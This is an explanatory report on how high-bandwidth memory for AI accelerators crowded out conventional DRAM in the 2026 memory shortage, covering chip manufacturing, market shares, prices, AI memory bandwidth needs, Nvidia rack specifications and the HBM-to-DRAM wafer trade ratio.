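# How high-bandwidth memory for AI chips crowded out ordinary DRAM in the 2026 memory shortage

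## What DRAM and HBM are, and who makes them

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of computers, phones and servers. It holds the data and instructions that a processor is using, and loses them when the power goes off. In 2026, demand for DRAM exceeded supply worldwide, and its price multiplied.

In February 2026, Mochizuki (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large companies had warned since January that a lack of DRAM would constrain production. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, expected thinner margins on the iPhone. Elon Musk said Tesla would either "hit the chip wall" or have to build its own memory factory. Memory buyers had known of the problem for some months. The Korean maker SK Hynix had said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its 2026 chip production, according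 to Cyprus Mail's *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025).

Mochizuki traced the shortage to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron's shift to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked form of DRAM that sits beside the processor in AI accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs. The shift left less factory space for the plain DRAM in phones and PCs. Mochizuki's article cites an estimate by TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, that HBM would take 23% of DRAM wafer output in 2026, up from 19% the year before. The article also says the three companies had moved "the bulk" of their manufacturing, research and investment to HBM in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, which overstates the shift in manufacturing.

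### From cell to module

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell that consists of one transistor and one capacitor. A charged capacitor stands for a 1 and an empty one for a 0. The transistor is a switch: when it opens, the charge flows onto a wire, the bitline, and a sensor at the end of the wire detects it. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the memory has to rewrite its contents many times a second, which is why engineers call it "dynamic". (NAND flash, the memory that stores photos and files, works differently and keeps its data without power.)

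For decades, makers got more memory out of the same silicon by shrinking the cell. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the cell's capacitor to a bucket that has narrowed into a drinking straw. The capacitor is now nearly a hundred times as tall as it is wide and holds only tens of thousands of electrons, a signal so faint that small variations in manufacturing or temperature can cause errors. At the industry's fastest, density grew about a hundredfold in a decade, but it has only doubled over the past ten years. Making more memory therefore depends far more than it once did on adding factory capacity.

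A memory factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. Its machines build hundreds of copies of the same circuit on each wafer, and a saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. The share of dies that pass their tests is the yield. The maker packages the working dies and, for PCs and servers, mounts them on a small circuit board called a module. Engineers measure a die's capacity in gigabits and a module's in gigabytes. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so a 16-gigabit die holds two gigabytes, and eight of them make a 16-gigabyte module.

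A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The recent DRAM nodes are called 1a, 1b and 1c, each finer than the one before, so that more bits fit on a wafer. Patel and colleagues estimate that a Samsung 1c wafer produces roughly 70% more bits than a 1a wafer if yields are equal. A new node's yields are lower at first because many of its dies are faulty, and changing over the equipment can also reduce a factory's wafer output for a while.

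### Wafers, bits and dollars

Analysts measure the industry's output in three ways. Wafer input is the number of wafers that factories start, usually per month. Bit supply is the total capacity of the memory they produce. Revenue is what buyers pay for that memory.

*AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, equates 900,000 wafers a month with about 40% of global DRAM output, which implies a total of roughly 2.25 million wafers a month. TrendForce (2025) relayed an estimate from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that world capacity, measured in bits, would reach 40 exabytes in 2026 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). That estimate now looks low. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that the research firm Counterpoint put third-quarter revenue at nearly $200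 billion and the average price at $1.90 a gigabit. Dividing revenue by price gives about 13 exabytes for that quarter alone.

The number of bits on a wafer depends on the manufacturing process and the type of memory. A finer process node yields more bits per wafer, while HBM yields fewer because a gigabyte of it uses much more silicon than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2026 HBM will take about 22% of DRAM wafer input and supply about 9% of the bits. News stories may call either figure HBM's "share" of DRAM.

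A memory company's revenue can rise even when it ships less memory, so a record quarter is not evidence that it made more. In the last quarter of 2025, Micron shipped about 4% fewer bits than in the quarter before, but its revenue rose 12.4% because its average price rose about 17%, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026).

### The kinds of DRAM

All DRAM uses the same kind of cell. Products differ in the circuits around the cells, the speed and power at which they exchange data with the processor, and their packaging. "Conventional DRAM" means every kind except HBM.

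| Kind | What it is | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 | The older standard for PC and server memory | Older computers, televisions, network and industrial equipment |
| DDR5 | The current standard for PC and server memory | New PCs, laptops and servers |
| LPDDR | Low-power DRAM | Phones, thin laptops, some AI servers |
| RDIMM | A server module, now mostly with DDR5 chips; an extra chip relays commands so that one processor can work with many modules | Servers |
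| HBM | DRAM dies in a vertical stack | AI accelerators |

An RDIMM is a module, not a separate kind of chip, so a maker can sell DDR5 dies to a laptop company or put them in modules for a data centre. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI’s golden ticket*, notes that Nvidia's plan to use LPDDR in AI systems makes it compete with Apple and every Android phone maker for the same supply. AI therefore competes with consumer devices for conventional DRAM as well as for factory space.

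HBM is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside the processor in the same package. The maker thins the DRAM dies, stacks eight or twelve of them, and connects them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical electrical connections that run through the dies. A base die under the stack links the memory to the processor. Because the distance is so short, the connection can be very wide. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation on sale, has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary DDR5 module. Samsung's HBM4 runs each line at 11.7 gigabits a second, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, a report on the Korean news site iNews24. That comes to about three terabytes a second for one stack, compared with about 50 gigabytes a second for a common DDR5 module. IEEE Spectrum, the engineering magazine, describes HBM as the industry's attempt to get around the slowing of Moore's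 Law by building upwards.

An HBM stack begins as DRAM on an ordinary wafer. The production lines for HBM also make the standard DRAM in servers and PCs (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). The number of wafers is fixed in the short run, so a wafer used for one product can't be used for the other. Manufacturers can also use their best equipment for HBM. Samsung, for example, builds the DRAM dies of its HBM4 on the 1c node, while its competitors started theirs on 1b.

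Makers can also move capacity from HBM back to other DRAM. SK Hynix had trouble in 2026 with the data signals of its HBM4, and customers took longer to approve it. TrendForce found in June that the company had meanwhile switched some HBM capacity to server DDR5 and LPDDR5, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* on iNews24. Makers can therefore change at least part of the split of wafers between HBM and other DRAM within months.

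### The makers

Three companies dominate both markets. The DRAM shares below are TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026, published in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The HBM shares are for the second quarter and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Both are shares of revenue, and the HBM column adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

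| Maker | Country | Share of DRAM, Q3 2026 | Share of HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 37.8% | 33% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 28.7% | 50% |
| Micron | United States | 20.6% | 18% |

SK Hynix led the HBM business through the first years of the AI boom and still had 64% of it in the second quarter of 2025. Samsung has caught up quickly with HBM4. 권 reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung passed SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based the estimate on export statistics from the Korean regions where the two companies make or package HBM, so it is weaker evidence than company accounts.

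The two companies' total DRAM revenue that quarter was $72.8 billion and $55.3 billion, so by Bernstein's figures HBM would be only 12% to 14% of each company's DRAM revenue. This comparison is rough because it combines Bernstein's estimates with another firm's. The share is far below an earlier TrendForce forecast, reported in TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*, that HBM would bring in more than 30% of the industry's DRAM revenue in 2025. HBM sales have kept growing, but by late 2026 conventional DRAM had become so expensive that HBM's share of revenue was falling.

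The largest DRAM maker after Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron is China's CXMT. It took 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). The big three's TrendForce shares add up to 87%. CXMT's growth has made the common claim that they control 95% of world supply, repeated in CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, out of date. Some smaller Taiwanese companies, including Nanya and Winbond, make older types such as DDR4 and have filled gaps the big three left as they moved to newer nodes.

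### Contract and spot prices

Large buyers, such as PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies, negotiate a contract price with the manufacturer for a set period, often a quarter. The spot price is what traders and smaller buyers pay for immediate delivery. Spot prices can change daily and usually rise first in a shortage, but they apply to much less memory. Either price may be quoted per chip or per gigabit. TechRadar gives a contract price of $48 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in September 2026, which is $3 a gigabit, or $24 a gigabyte.

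The three makers set HBM prices once a year, so the steep quarterly rises in conventional DRAM prices from the second half of 2025 did not immediately carry over to HBM.

The shortage has changed how companies buy memory. A manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung had begun to review supply contracts about every quarter instead of once a year. The biggest customers, by contrast, have signed agreements for several years. TechInsights predicts in its *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* that such agreements will make large buyers less dependent on the spot market and may calm price swings. By late 2026, price ceilings in long-term agreements covered nearly half of the volume customers bought, according to TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq. A reported rise in contract prices may therefore apply in full to a small manufacturer but only up to the agreed ceiling for a cloud company.

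### Boom and bust

DRAM has swung between shortage and glut since the 1970s. Demand can jump within months, while a new factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and takes years to build and bring to full production. When memory runs short, prices and profits soar and every maker starts to expand. Much of the new capacity then arrives at about the same time.

Makers have little reason to cut back when prices fall, because they have already paid for the building and the machines. They do better to keep running wafers as long as a chip sells for more than the cash cost of making it. They also keep working on the next node through a slump, which adds more bits. During the pandemic shortage, Patel and colleagues write, anxious customers placed double and triple orders, and makers could no longer tell real demand from panic.

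From 1993, Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from one or two megabytes to between four and eight, just as PC sales were climbing. DRAM ran short, and the leading makers' gross margins rose well above 50%. In 1995 and 1996, companies announced about 50 new chip factories. Supply then overtook demand, and prices fell by more than 60%. Busts like this one cut the number of significant DRAM makers from about 20 in the mid-1990s to three or four today. The last glut before the present shortage came in 2023, when the industry held 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* (2025).

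Most earlier booms ended within a year or two. Patel and colleagues expect the AI boom to be larger and last longer. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed the chip industry since the 1980s, told Roytburg that it is the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". About three years earlier, when the memory business was losing money, an executive at a memory maker told Shih he was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start building a new factory. Shih thinks that downturn was the right time to start.

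## How much memory an AI system uses

### Why accelerators need bandwidth

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It generates text one token at a time (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Each token requires a calculation in every layer of the model, and each layer has its own weights. The processor's built-in memory can't hold all the weights, so the accelerator reads them from HBM again for each new token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, therefore limits how fast the model generates text.

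A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's specifications list the Blackwell GPU's HBM bandwidth as 8,000 GB a second, so the GPU can read all the weights about 114 times a second (8,000 ÷ 70). Each token requires one full read, which limits a single user to about 114 tokens a second. A PC with two ordinary DDR5 modules reads roughly 90 GB a second. Even if the model fitted in its memory, the PC could read the weights only about once a second, and a paragraph of 100 tokens would take more than a minute. A faster processor wouldn't help, because it would still have to wait for data from memory.

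The model also has to use data from the conversation so far. For every earlier token, each layer stores two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes a number, that is 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 × 2 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 GB. The accelerator then reads 103 GB for each new token, and its limit falls from 114 tokens a second to 78. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical review of Nvidia's newest rack, lists text generation with large KV caches among the jobs that gain from faster memory.

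Operators get around part of the limit by batching, which means reading the weights once to generate the next token for many users. Each user still needs a separate cache. For 32 users with 10,000 tokens of context each, the caches take up 105 GB, bringing the total with the weights to 175 GB. A Blackwell GPU can read that amount about 46 times a second and produce one token per user each time, or nearly 1,500 tokens a second in total. One such user alone would get about 109 tokens a second. Batching therefore raises output more than thirteenfold, but it almost fills the GPU's memory, so serving more users or longer conversations takes more HBM.

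Reading a prompt depends less on memory bandwidth than writing an answer does, because the accelerator has the whole prompt at the start and can process thousands of its tokens in one pass through the weights. Its speed is limited mainly by arithmetic, so it can use slower memory. Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX for this work, a chip with 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. SemiAnalysis put its bandwidth at 2 TB a second, against 20.5 TB a second for the regular Rubin GPU with HBM, and estimated that switching from HBM to GDDR7 cut the memory cost per gigabyte by more than half.

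Many of the largest models are sparse. They divide their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. A sparse model might have a trillion weights and use 32 billion of them per token. At one byte per weight, generating a token for a single user requires reading 32 GB, less than half as much as in the 70 GB example. But the system needs six Blackwell GPUs to keep all 1,000 GB in memory, since the next token may need any of the experts. Batching reduces the saving in bandwidth, because different users' tokens use different experts and a large batch reads most of the model. The largest case in Nvidia's projections of text generation speed for the Vera Rubin rack, Blackwell's successor, is a sparse model with two trillion weights and 400,000 tokens in its cache.

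Memory built into the processor is faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per bit. The Groq 3, a chip that Nvidia sells for generating answers quickly, has about 500 megabytes of this memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Storing the 70 GB model would take about 140 of these chips.

### One chip and one rack

The most widely repeated figures on AI memory use come from Bloomberg, where Mochizuki wrote that Nvidia's Blackwell chip comes with 192 GB, six times what a powerful PC needs. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 of these chips, has 13.4 TB of memory, enough for a thousand high-end smartphones or a few hundred powerful PCs.

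Some retellings attribute the whole rack's memory to a single chip, which overstates the chip's memory by a factor of 72. Bloomberg's own numbers are sound. Its comparison of one chip to six powerful PCs implies 32 GB per PC, and the rack's 13.4 TB would equip about 420 such PCs. Split among a thousand phones, 13.4 TB would give each one 13.4 GB, and high-end phones have 12 or 16 GB. One Blackwell chip has enough memory for about 14 phones.

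The rack's total of 13.4 TB is slightly less than the 13.8 TB that 72 GPUs with 192 GB each would have. Each GPU's stacks physically hold 192 GB, but Nvidia makes only 186 GB available to the user. Its specifications list 372 GB for a "superchip", a board with two GPUs and one CPU, which is 186 GB per GPU and 13.4 TB for all 72. The next version of the rack, the GB300, has a similar gap. Its GPUs nominally have 288 GB, of which 278 GB is usable, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The larger figure is the one that matters for memory makers, because they have to produce the full physical capacity.

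Bloomberg counted only the HBM. The NVL72 also has 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs, which prepare the work and pass data to the GPUs. Each comes with up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, for a total of up to 17 TB per rack, more than its HBM. Phones use LPDDR too, so they compete directly with these CPUs for memory. At 13.4 GB per phone, the CPUs' memory would supply nearly 1,300 phones, and the whole rack holds enough DRAM for almost 2,300.

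A Grace CPU reads this second pool of memory at up to 512 GB a second, a sixteenth of one GPU's HBM speed. The pool can still free up HBM by holding KV caches that the GPUs don't need at the moment. The link between CPU and GPU then determines how quickly a cache can return to HBM. In May, TrendForce (2026) judged that HBM was too expensive to deploy broadly for AI's growing data, and expected flash drives to hold some of that data as well.

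| Rack | HBM per GPU | HBM speed per GPU | HBM per rack | LPDDR5X per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | 192 GB, of which 186 usable | 8 TB/s | 13.4 TB | 17 TB |
| GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) | 288 GB, of which 278 usable | 8 TB/s | 20 TB | 17 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 20.7 TB | up to 54 TB |

The rack totals, including those for the GB300, come from Nvidia. From the GB200 to Vera Rubin, HBM per rack grew by about half, while the maximum LPDDR5X more than tripled. That maximum, 54 TB, would be enough for 4,000 phones, but many racks will probably have less. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia decided to halve the LPDDR5X on its Vera Rubin boards because it expected the memory to stay scarce through 2027. Half of 54 TB is still more conventional DRAM than a GB200 rack contains.

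### The forecast of 70% growth

Bloomberg's article also cited a forecast that demand for HBM would rise 70% in 2026. The forecast comes from TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025), published in October, which put the growth at more than 70%, after more than 130% in 2025. TrendForce expected AI server shipments to grow by only a little over 20% in 2026. If both forecasts held, the average AI server would have about 40% more HBM than the year before.

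Custom AI chips account for much of that increase. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, and in October 2025 TrendForce expected shipments of custom chips to overtake those of GPUs during 2026. These chips used to have less memory than Nvidia's, but in June 2026 TrendForce said they were moving from 96 or 192 GB each to 216 or 288 GB. A chip that goes from 96 to 216 GB needs 2.25 times as much HBM, so demand would rise even if Google and Amazon bought no more chips.

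Nvidia is adding to HBM demand in 2026 mainly by shipping more GPUs, since Rubin has about as much HBM per GPU as the previous generation. TrendForce expected at the time that capacity would also jump in 2027, to 384 GB per GPU, with a chip called Rubin Ultra.

In May 2025, TrendForce (2025) forecast that HBM shipments would pass 30 billion gigabits in 2026. That is 3.75 exabytes, enough for about 13 million GPUs with 288 GB each. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a somewhat lower projection from Commercial Times of 3 exabytes of high-speed memory, including GDDR7, for cloud computing. Both forecasts were made before the worst of the shortage.

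The makers probably did not deliver 70% more. TrendForce estimated in June that HBM's share of all DRAM bits would rise only from about 8% at the end of 2025 to 9% at the end of 2026. For HBM supply to grow 70% with such a small change in share, total DRAM output would have to grow by about half within a year, in an industry short of factory space. Rounding may explain some of the mismatch, but the rest suggests that customers wanted considerably more HBM than they got.

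### Fewer layers for Rubin Ultra

Nvidia has repeatedly scaled back its plans for Rubin Ultra, which it intends to launch in the second half of 2027. The original design joined four GPU dies and 16 HBM stacks in one package with 1 TB of memory. In June 2026 Wccftech relayed reports that Nvidia would return to two dies, and attributed the change to the difficulty of making such a large package without warping. Halving the number of dies would by itself roughly halve the memory per package, so this first cut is weak evidence of the shortage's effect.

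Until the middle of 2026, Nvidia planned to use twelve-layer stacks of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. In August, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had begun to consider three alternatives with fewer layers, older memory or both. TrendForce gave two reasons. The general DRAM shortage would limit the wafers that makers could spare for HBM in 2027, and nobody yet knew when twelve-layer HBM4E would pass its tests or how good its yields would be.

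The options below assume that the two-die chip has eight stacks, as Rubin does. In these designs, an HBM4E die holds 4 GB and an HBM4 die holds 3 GB.

| Stack | Memory per stack | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4E, 12 layers (original plan) | 48 GB | 384 GB |
| HBM4, 12 layers | 36 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM4E, 8 layers | 32 GB | 256 GB |
| HBM4, 8 layers | 24 GB | 192 GB |

The samples Nvidia is known to have tested are consistent with this table. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) cited a report by the technology site The Information that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with 192 or 256 GB of memory. Either amount is less than the Rubin GPUs already in production have.

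By September, reports suggested that Nvidia would use the smallest memory option for Rubin Ultra. *内存砍下的成本给网络！机构给英伟达Rubin Ultra降配算了一笔账* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, summarised an analysis by SemiAnalysis, according to which Nvidia had cut the memory from 384 GB to 192 GB, with eight layers of HBM4. Wang's *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, also reported a move towards eight layers. A 27 October headline on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, listed beneath 许's later article *高盛存储专家会*, made the same claim. Eight layers therefore look likely, but the reports rely on analysts and trade sources, and Nvidia had not settled the specification in August.

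The October headline added that GPU bandwidth had fallen by 13%. That figure matches a change to Rubin, the chip already on sale, rather than an effect of Rubin Ultra's shorter stacks. Nvidia advertised 22 TB a second for Rubin in February and now lists 19.2 TB (Nexithon Technologies, *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised*, 2026). The capacity stayed at 288 GB. At the lower bandwidth, Rubin can read the 70 GB model's weights about 274 times a second instead of 314.

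A shorter stack can be as fast as a taller one, because the number of layers determines how much a stack holds, while bandwidth depends on the number of stacks, the width of their connections and the speed of each line. SemiAnalysis therefore argued that Nvidia was giving up capacity, which its customers needed less than bandwidth, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*. Accelerators spend a growing share of their time generating text, where cost per unit of bandwidth matters more than cost per gigabyte. The firm estimated that memory had reached about 40% of the system's cost and that the smaller configuration would reduce this to 28%. But lower capacity limits how much work fits on each chip. In the earlier example, the 32 users' caches and the 70 GB model would nearly fill a 192 GB chip, however fast its memory. Nvidia would have to spread the work over more GPUs, and SemiAnalysis expected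 much of the money saved on memory to go into the network between them.

Building each HBM stack with eight layers of DRAM instead of twelve cuts the number of DRAM dies per GPU by a third. Phone and PC makers may gain little from this, because the dies saved on one GPU could go into another. TrendForce describes the number of layers as a trade-off between the memory on each GPU and the number of GPUs Nvidia can ship. Even with the smaller configurations under discussion, the firm expected HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. Several cloud companies were also considering putting less HBM in their next custom chips.

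### What the cloud companies are spending

Most of these systems go to a few buyers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together raised their capital spending from $217 billion in 2024 to about $360 billion in 2025, by Bloomberg's count. In February 2026, Bloomberg estimated that the four would spend $650 billion that year.

The companies have since raised their spending plans. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their guidance at the end of October and got $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft had just lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity.

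Spending totals depend on what each source counts. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, while Bloomberg gives $217 billion. Spending has therefore roughly tripled in two years by one count and grown somewhat more by the other. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives as much as $828 billion for 2026, but for five companies.

Large cloud companies' capital spending is a poor measure of how much memory they receive, because it also covers land, buildings, power equipment and networks, and it rises when memory prices do. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of this spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that the companies' total capital spending will rise 98% in 2026, while contract prices for server DRAM will rise about 270%. Much of the extra spending therefore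 covers higher memory prices.

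## Why a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the silicon

The wafers needed for one gigabyte of HBM could have yielded roughly three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, a figure the memory industry calls the trade ratio. A Blackwell GPU's 192 GB of HBM is as much memory as six powerful PCs have, but making it takes as many wafers as making the memory for about 18 of those PCs.

The best-known estimate comes from Micron, whose chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on an earnings call in December 2025 that the ratio of HBM to DDR5 was three to one and "only increases with future generations of HBM", according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Otto's *Micron* (2026) reports that Manish Bhatia, the company's head of global operations, said in May 2026 that the ratio was more than three and repeated that it was rising. At the Hot Chips conference in August,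 Micron put the ratio at about three for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If that figure is right and the ratio grows with each generation, HBM4 must be above three.

Micron benefits when customers and investors expect memory to stay scarce, so its figure needs checking. TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) also gives three times the wafer area, but this may repeat the industry's usual number. Better evidence comes from how makers build HBM, die sizes, and estimates of total output.

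### From wafer to finished stack

Micron's product guide *High-bandwidth memory* lists three kinds of wafer: one for DRAM dies with TSVs, one for the thicker DRAM dies without TSVs that go on top of the stack, and one for the base dies.

Makers form HBM's memory cells much as they do DDR5's, but they lay out the die differently. An HBM die exchanges data over many channels at once, so it needs more circuits around its cells. It also has many banks, which are blocks of cells that can work independently. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, twice as many as an HBM3E die. All these circuits take up wafer area that cells could have used.

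The TSVs take up more area. They are narrow holes etched into the silicon and filled with copper, and SK Hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 of them, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Uneven processing or stray copper can ruin a die, which also lowers yield. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) calls the special equipment for making TSVs the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, so the industry now measures HBM capacity by the number of wafers its TSV equipment can handle. Switching a line back to DDR5 is probably easier, because DDR5 can skip these steps.

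Next, the maker adds tiny solder bumps to the front of the wafer, attaches it to a carrier for support, and thins the wafer by grinding the back until the copper in the TSVs is exposed. It then adds bumps to the back. Top dies need bumps on only one side, since nothing sits above them.

An HBM4 stack can be up to 775 micrometres tall, the thickness of a single wafer before thinning. In a 12-layer stack, 13 dies and the gaps between them have to fit within that height, which leaves an average of about 60 micrometres for each die and its gap. The top die is thicker than the rest, so the others have to be even thinner. Thinning uses no extra wafer area, but it takes time, and thin dies warp and break easily. ServeTheHome reports that SK Hynix had to roughly halve the thickness of the dies and the gaps to build a 16-layer HBM3E stack.

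Makers test HBM dies before stacking them and use only those that pass. They also test ordinary DRAM dies, but a smaller share of HBM dies pass. Patel and colleagues think makers lose more HBM at this stage than in packaging, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power through the TSVs to the upper dies. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, estimate that Samsung's yield on its 1c node was only about 50% in 2025. But new nodes have low yields for any product, so this figure doesn't measure the yield penalty for HBM.

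Machines then stack 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies on a base die. The TSVs are about 40 micrometres apart, and the machines must align each die to within a few micrometres or less. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and bond each layer separately with heat and pressure. SK Hynix melts all the solder joints in one step and then fills the gaps with resin. Patel and colleagues consider SK Hynix's method far more productive, but ServeTheHome, reporting on the SK Hynix talk, describes the film method as highly productive, so the difference in speed is uncertain.

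Bonding lowers yield, because a warped or misplaced die can break connections, and it requires machines that few companies make. Until late 2024, the Korean company Hanmi supplied all of SK Hynix's bonding machines. SK Hynix then placed a large order that included machines from a rival, Hanwha, and in April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that without them, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its main HBM products within months, if not weeks. SK Hynix persuaded Hanmi to send the engineers back by placing a small new order.

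After a final test of the whole stack, a packaging plant mounts it beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring fine enough for thousands of connections. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a stack from a Blackwell Ultra accelerator, with twelve 24-gigabit DRAM dies from Micron on top of a base die. A GPU with 288 GB needs eight such stacks, and one bad stack can spoil a package with seven good ones and an expensive processor.

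Mounting takes up packaging capacity, but it wastes DRAM only if something fails in the process. SK Hynix has told investors that its advanced packaging lines are full through 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Here's why HBM is coming for your PC's RAM*. Full packaging lines limit how much HBM a company can sell without changing how many wafers each gigabyte takes.

### Fewer bits on each wafer

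The simplest way to compare dies is by density, in gigabits per square millimetre. SK Hynix's DDR4 on the 1z node, the one before 1a, has a density of 0.296, while its HBM3 has 0.16. Patel and colleagues calculate that the DDR4 fits 85% more bits into the same area.

SK Hynix gives the size of HBM4 as 12.8 by 11 millimetres, or 140.8 square millimetres. *NOVA* (Jung, Min and Kim, 2026), a chip design study from the Korean university KAIST, uses the same area. Each die holds 24 gigabits, or 0.17 gigabits per square millimetre. The DRAM dies may be slightly smaller than the finished part, which would make their density a little higher.

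The table compares HBM4 with other chips. The DDR5 densities follow from die sizes in TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology*, and those for LPDDR5X and GDDR7 come from Ahmad and colleagues. The 1y node is older than 1z.

| Chip | Node | Gigabits per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5, SK Hynix | 1y | 0.21 |
| DDR5, Samsung | 1y | 0.22 |
| DDR5, Micron | 1z | 0.24 |
| LPDDR5X | 1a | 0.34 |
| LPDDR5X | 1b | 0.45 |
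| GDDR7, Samsung | 1b | 0.31 |
| HBM4, SK Hynix | 1b | 0.17 |

On the 1b node, LPDDR5X is about 2.6 times as dense as HBM4. Even the DDR5 chips on much older nodes are denser. The 16-gigabit DDR5 dies in the table measure 66 to 75 square millimetres, about half the area of an HBM4 die, which holds only 50% more data. These published sizes contradict Tom's Hardware, which attributes the trade ratio partly to HBM dies being smaller than those on ordinary memory modules.

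Patel and colleagues attribute the low density of HBM to its TSVs. The holes themselves are probably only part of the reason, since Jung and colleagues estimate that doubling their number would add 5.45 square millimetres, or about 4%, to an HBM4 die. GDDR7 has no TSVs, but on the 1b node it is still about 30% less dense than LPDDR5X because it needs larger circuits for fast access. HBM also has to move a lot of data at once, so similar circuits probably account for much of its extra area.

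Finer nodes have done little to lower the trade ratio. TrendForce said in 2024 that HBM4 would have twice as many data connections as HBM3E and a larger die, but the same 24 gigabits per die. Samsung moved from the 1a node for HBM3E to 1c for HBM4, which made the cells smaller and, according to Ahmad and colleagues, freed space for the additional TSVs. In ordinary DRAM, the same two steps raise bits per wafer by roughly 70%. The trade ratio therefore rises when makers use a finer node to fit more bits into DDR5 but more connections into HBM.

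A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 445 HBM4 dies, which hold around 1,340 GB. That is enough for 37 stacks of 12 dies, or the memory of fewer than five Rubin GPUs. The same wafer could hold about 1,860 LPDDR5X dies of 16 gigabits each, or around 3,700 GB. This is 2.8 times as much memory, compared with 2.6 times based on density alone, because the larger HBM4 dies leave more unused space at the wafer's round edge. The estimate ignores the gaps that makers leave for the saw and uses LPDDR5X in place of DDR5 on the same node.

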